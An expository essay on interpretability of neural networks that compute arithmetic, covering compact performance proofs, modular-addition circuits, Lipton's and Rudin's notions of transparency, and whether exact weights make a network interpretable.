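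For a prime p, the powers of a suitable number give all the nonzero remainders modulo p. With p = 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, for exponents 0 to 5. Multiplying 4 by 5 then amounts to adding their exponents, 4 and 5, which gives 9, or 3 modulo 6. The answer is 3³, or 6 modulo 7, which matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. In a transformer trained with p = 113, the weights had only a few frequencies once the numbers were arranged by exponent. The network was using the method for addition on the exponents.

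Large language models fit such formulas much less consistently. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identified directions that control a model's answers to addition and subtraction problems with numbers below 100. Copying the values along these directions from one problem to another often changed the answer accordingly. The directions closest to periodic waves accounted for 84% of this effect in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

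### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

A fit of 95% doesn't show how much the other 5% could matter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by assuming the worst case for everything an explanation leaves out. It turns the explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a test of both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity, because a good explanation should give a high bound with little computation.

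Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simple explanation of these networks is that attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies what it attends to. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could measure the true accuracy by testing them all.

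| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking one kind of cancellation | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention returns a weighted average. If the correct answer scores highest when the largest and last numbers appear with any one of the others, it also scores highest when the others appear together. The third proof saves more work by bounding different parts of the network separately. But the worst cases for two parts may require different inputs, so they can't occur together. If a number adds 10 to a score through one part and subtracts 10 through another, the effects cancel, but separate bounds don't account for this. Tracking such cancellations raised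 the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Running the networks on every input shows that they are almost always right, so their accuracy is well above the 70.2% lower bound. The gap arises because the explanation leaves out some of what the networks do, and the proof treats whatever is left out pessimistically. According to the explanation, for example, attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern was about 620 times stronger than the next one in the relevant matrix, and networks that followed it more closely tended to get higher bounds for the same amount of computation. The relationship was only moderate, explaining 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

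A larger obstacle is that small unexplained errors can grow when a proof combines them. The same attention matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers approximated each of these separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy was close to zero. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, a bound may be loose even when no one has overlooked any part of the algorithm.

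Yip and colleagues applied the approach to modular addition. Their explanation treats the hidden layer as an approximate integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)) · cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The integral runs over a full turn of φ. Each hidden unit has a phase φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the score in the formula. This explains why each trained unit's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase.

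The curve is never steeper than 2, which limits how far each rectangle's area can be from the true area. The bound therefore covers every input, but computing it takes only about as many steps as there are hidden units and possible numbers. It limits the approximation error for the main part of the hidden layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. The table gives errors relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be useless.

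| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The proved bounds are about 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Rectangles that cover too much in one place partly make up for gaps nearby, and Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to calculate how much. The explanation fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their hidden units. In those 100, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies, and the median proved bound for these was 0.40.

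## Judging whether an exact setting counts as interpretability

A network can express a rule exactly and still leave a reader with no idea how it works, so whether exact weights make it interpretable depends on how we define the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and asked that every such claim specify a definition. Mistry and colleagues gave a definition for arithmetic modules that is stricter than most in one respect and much looser in others.

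### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton calls a model transparent if a person can understand how it works, which can mean three things. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as a step in a decision tree that tests whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

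These terms are still in use, for instance in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too strong, because a person can work out 2a + 3b by hand without knowing what a and b measure.

Lipton also says that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A very deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

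### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using black boxes for decisions such as bail and parole, even with an explanation attached. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%. Rudin would rather constrain the original model so that people can understand it. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 pieces of information. Three if-then rules, based mainly on age and past offences, predict it about as well.

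Rudin doesn't believe that one definition of interpretability can serve every field. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, require only that a model obey constraints, suited to its field, that make it easier for people to understand. They describe training such a model as minimising

prediction error + C × (interpretability penalty)

where C sets the strength of the penalty. Madsen and Johansen's loss has the same form, with the distance of the weights from −1, 0 and 1 as the penalty. Arithmetic modules therefore fit Rudin's programme, but they have an unusual goal. Rudin's models predict uncertain events, for which no exact rule exists, and a footnote in the 2021 paper excludes formulas that merely calculate a deterministic function. Addition is such a function.

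### What the NALM definition covers

Mistry and colleagues call a module interpretable if someone can set its weights so that it provably expresses the rule. But none of Lipton's notions of interpretability requires a model to be correct. For example, a module meant to add two inputs is completely transparent if its weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but it is wrong because it averages them.

The formal requirement doesn't guarantee decomposability, because it covers only the weights and the resulting formula, not the meaning of the inputs. Every part of force = mass × acceleration has a meaning, but mass and acceleration had theirs before they entered the module. The requirement also sets no limit on size, so a module can meet it without being simulatable.

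It also ignores training, and few of these modules are algorithmically transparent. A plain weighted sum is transparent in this sense because enough varied examples leave only one best set of weights, but a neural multiplication unit (NMU) can get stuck at (0, 0) when it should learn (1, 1).

### Weights that a module could have but doesn't

The definition requires only that suitable weights exist, so even an NMU stuck at (0, 0) counts as interpretable with respect to multiplication. This is an odd result for anyone who wants to understand a particular trained module.

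The definition makes more sense as a statement about designs. If no weights express the rule, as with a ReLU network and multiplication, training cannot produce a network from which someone could read it. Where such weights exist, Mistry and colleagues add in their description of the field, the module should also learn them. Zhang and colleagues would call what the formula alone provides generic interpretability. A user needs specific interpretability, which depends on the weights' actual values.

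*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) builds on a method by Leandro that trains a network until its weights are whole numbers, so that a logical formula can be read from its connections. Truth values in Łukasiewicz logic range from 0 to 1. A unit adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then clips the result to that range. With two weights of 1 and a constant of −1, "true and true" gives 1 and "true and false" gives 0, so the unit computes "and". With a constant of 0, it computes "or". If either weight were 0.7 instead of 1, the unit would compute neither "and" nor "or".

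The paper analyses two training strategies that guarantee whole-number weights. Whole-number weights make the formula readable, but not necessarily correct. Training could still produce "or" where the task needs "and", although a reader would at least see the mistake.

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a method that learns a weighted circuit, extracts a logical formula from it, and adds the missing proof that the circuit, the formula and the target rule agree throughout a stated domain, in exact arithmetic. The trained weights themselves express the rule, so the argument doesn't depend on hypothetical better ones.

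### Every network is already a formula

Anyone can write out a trained network as one long equation that gives its output exactly, so if an exact formula were enough for interpretability, every network would be interpretable.

For ReLU networks, the equation has a simple form. The input space divides into finitely many regions, and the network computes one weighted sum of its inputs on each. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) finds these sums from the pattern of on and off units that each input produces. A classifier then turns the sums into probabilities. A list of the regions and their sums describes the network exactly.

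The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y − x) computes the larger of two numbers, x and y. It has four regions, depending on the sign of x and on whether y is greater than x. The output is x in two of them and y in the other two. Merging the regions with the same output recovers the rule.

Trained networks rarely simplify like this. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units to classify points in a plane. The training points alone fell into 266 regions, though that is far fewer than the 4.2 million conceivable on/off patterns of the hidden units. Another network, with ten hidden units, classified small images as boots or bags and had 78 regions. Each region needs 784 weights per class, so the full list for both classes has about 122,000 weights, while the network has about 6,300. Depth makes the problem worse. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*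 (2026) cites a proof by Montúfar and colleagues that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Chu and colleagues call a model interpretable if it provides these weights in closed form, a standard that every ReLU network meets. They concede that the weights can be cluttered and hard to understand. To make them clearer, they trained a network whose weights were sparse and never negative. On the harder of two image tasks, its accuracy was 86.7%, against 86.8% without the constraints. The list of regions was exact in both cases, so it was the constraints that made the network easier to read.

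A list of 122,000 weights is completely faithful to the model but explains very little. Such lists also count against Rudin's remark that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and the model would have been interpretable all along.

The NALM definition avoids this problem because it compares a network with a separately stated rule. Writing a boot classifier as 78 weighted sums doesn't connect it to any such rule, whereas the four regions of the other network reduce to "the larger of x and y". The rule must be separate because otherwise one could use the network's own equation as the rule, and the network would automatically meet the definition.

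### Inputs without a meaning

A reader can see from weights of (1, 1) that a module adds two numbers, but not what the numbers represent. Lipton points out that decomposability excludes models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. This matters because Mistry and colleagues recommend using arithmetic modules inside larger networks, for example to help an image network count objects. The module's inputs are then hidden values learned in training. It might add 17.2 and −3.9 perfectly without anyone knowing what either number stands for. When Madsen and Johansen's image network encoded each digit d as 10d − 9, the NMU's weights alone would have misled a reader.

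Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes why it is generally difficult to read a network's weights like a computer program, as researchers hope to do. One unit often contributes to several features of the computation, and its role depends on the context, so a weight between two units has no single meaning.

The meaning of a weight can be unclear even when the inputs are familiar. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. Exact rules have a similar problem when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose a module receives a price, the tax and the total, and should output the total. The weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) are all exact on every valid input. The first setting adds price and tax, and the second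 copies the total. The third halves the sum of all three inputs, which few people would accept as an account of how to find a total.

Researchers can sometimes discover what hidden inputs mean. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes an addition module inside a language model that represents each number by its positions on several circles. On a circle that repeats every 100, the numbers 16, 17 and 18 are very close together, so another feature, which separates odd from even numbers, helps tell them apart. Knowing what these inputs represent lets a person make sense of the module's calculations. But that knowledge comes from experiments, and an algebraic proof about the weights could not supply it.

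Designers can also decide in advance what the values in a component mean. *IGC* (2025) builds a calculator into a Llama language model and uses it to do arithmetic without writing out intermediate steps. The calculator is designed to work on numbers, but the language model still has to supply the right ones.

The weights of a network constructed from a rule may reveal what its inputs represent. When Goworek and colleagues withheld all information about Breakout, Claude Opus 5.5 still identified the ball, its trail and the paddle from the weights of the written network.

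### Exact formulas that are hard to follow

Some exact networks are far too large to read. The two-layer construction for the maximum of ten numbers has over a trillion units. Others are small but so compressed that they are still hard to understand. The eml formula for a product contains only 17 symbols, but a reader can check all of it and still not see why it multiplies. Small adders save parameters by using one number in several places, so no single explanation fits that number.

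Rudin often favours sparse models because people can keep only about five to nine things in mind at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gives a similar reason for symbolic regression, which searches for formulas short enough to inspect directly. But the work needed for one prediction also matters, and Lipton distinguishes it from the size of the model. A decision tree with 20 levels of questions can have a million end points, yet each prediction needs only 20 comparisons.

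A "reasonable time" is also subjective, though Lipton expects human limits to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. The time a person would need to work through the networks discussed here varies by much more than that. At ten seconds per multiplication, a two-input NMU would take half a minute, and the 815 nonzero weights of the written Breakout network would take a little over two hours. One step of Sketchpad, the vision-language model for long arithmetic, would take about 280 years, even if each of its 884 million weights were used only once.

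A large model may still be interpretable if a short description covers all its parts. *Interpretability in ML* gives the example of nearest-neighbour methods, which store the whole data set and answer by finding the stored examples most similar to a new one. The data may contain billions of points, but one sentence explains the method. Similarly, Yarotsky's ten-layer network for squares has 1,024 straight pieces but a one-line formula.

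The formula for squares determines every output, but the sentence about nearest neighbours holds for any data, so it can't be used to predict what a particular model will answer. For exact rules, the length of the shortest argument from the weights to the rule may be a better measure than the number of weights. The argument for the column adder needs two groups of cases, while the one for the eml product needs about eight lines of algebra, one for each use of the operation, and some of those lines involve complex numbers.

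### Certified behaviour without an explanation

Mohsenvand's check of 2,446 views establishes what Sketchpad outputs, but not how its weights produce the answers. Mohsenvand also trained the model further so that it could hold a conversation and decide when to calculate. This second version has different weights but passed the same check, with a smallest margin for addition of 6.67 instead of 3.02. Because both sets of weights pass, the check cannot explain how either set produces the answers.

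The experiments that traced multiplication to layer 20 gave a less clear result for addition. Mohsenvand shifted the model's internal numbers towards those typical of a different answer, which changed 31 of 80 addition steps at layer 18, 38 at layer 19 and 79 at layer 20. In the last layer, sums that produce a carry form a separate group from those that don't, but neither result shows how the model adds.

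Whether such a network meets the NALM definition depends on what "provable" means. Checking every case is a proof when there are finitely many, and if that is enough, any correct lookup table would be interpretable. But Mistry and colleagues also mention writing out the expression that the module calculates. Requiring that expression, rather than accepting a check of outputs alone, seems closer to what they meant.

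One could also reply that a user only needs a calculator to behave correctly. Rudin and colleagues themselves think interpretability is probably unnecessary when a model is fully reliable and an explanation would be trivial. Adding two digits seems to meet both conditions.

Readable parts can mislead users when there is no proof of what those parts do. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied networks that process each input separately and add the results in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. People usually interpret these networks by plotting each input's contribution at a sample of points. The plot will not show a sharp dip between two of those points, and three ReLU units are enough to make one. In an example from credit data, a user might conclude that one feature alone guarantees a positive decision, although a small change in either of two others can reverse it.

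Bassan and colleagues instead prove which inputs are enough to guarantee a decision while the others vary within a chosen range. In an ordinary network, the number of proofs needed to find the smallest such set can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The additive structure reduces this to a logarithmic number, after some preparation for each input. A proof is not the same as an explanation, but a design that people can read may also be much easier to prove things about.

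### Four questions for six networks

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when someone calls a network interpretable because it has exact weights:

1. Does the network follow the rule exactly on a stated set of inputs?
2. Can someone derive the rule from the weights it actually has?
3. Do its inputs and parts have meanings?
4. Can a person follow the whole calculation at this size?

The NALM definition covers only part of the first question. The table applies all four to networks from earlier sections.

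| Network | Exact? | Rule in the actual weights? | Meanings? | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMU at (1, 1) | Yes, for all real numbers | Yes | Yes, if the inputs have them | Yes |
| NALU at 0.98, meant to multiply | No | No, they give a slightly different rule | Yes, if the inputs have them | Yes |
| Tracr network that counts x | Almost, up to a fixed length; the error is about 10⁻²³ | Yes | Yes, every entry has a name | Yes, with the program beside it |
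| Ten-parameter adder | Not proved; it passed a test on 10,010 pairs | Only together with the architecture | Digits do; reused numbers may have several | Only with a separate explanation |
| Written Breakout network | No exact rule for the game; it matched its own strategy in every state tested | Yes | Yes | Yes, after translation into a program |
| Sketchpad | Yes, if the surrounding code is correct | No, only from its outputs | Worksheet cells do; weights don't | The worksheet, but not the network |

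With the NALU, a reader can easily see the intended rule instead of the actual one. If its gate selects multiplication and we ignore its tiny constant, it computes (x₁x₂)^0.98 for positive inputs. That formula is clear, but it gives 5.79 for 2 × 3 and about 759,000 for 1,000 × 1,000. A reader who rounds 0.98 to 1 will wrongly conclude that the module multiplies exactly.

Whether the adder counts as interpretable could change even if its weights stayed the same. A proof would settle the first question and a good account of the method might settle the fourth, but the parameter count has little to do with either.

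In the experiment on Takehi and colleagues' Breakout network, language models read the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 translated them into Python in about six minutes and GPT-6 Astra in about four. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed it, although it cannot yet write a strong network for the game. A person can then read a program instead of 815 weights, but has to trust the translation or check it. If the fourth question, "can a person follow it", allows such help, many more networks may pass, and the answer will depend partly on which tools the person has.

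Sketchpad is only partly interpretable. Its worksheet shows every digit and carry, so anyone who knows long multiplication can follow the method and check any step, but the network that fills in each cell is opaque. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculations people can understand from models they can understand only in part, and often prefer the first kind. For long arithmetic, the visible steps may be enough to find an error, but they don't explain why the network writes a 1 and carries a 1 when given 5 + 6.
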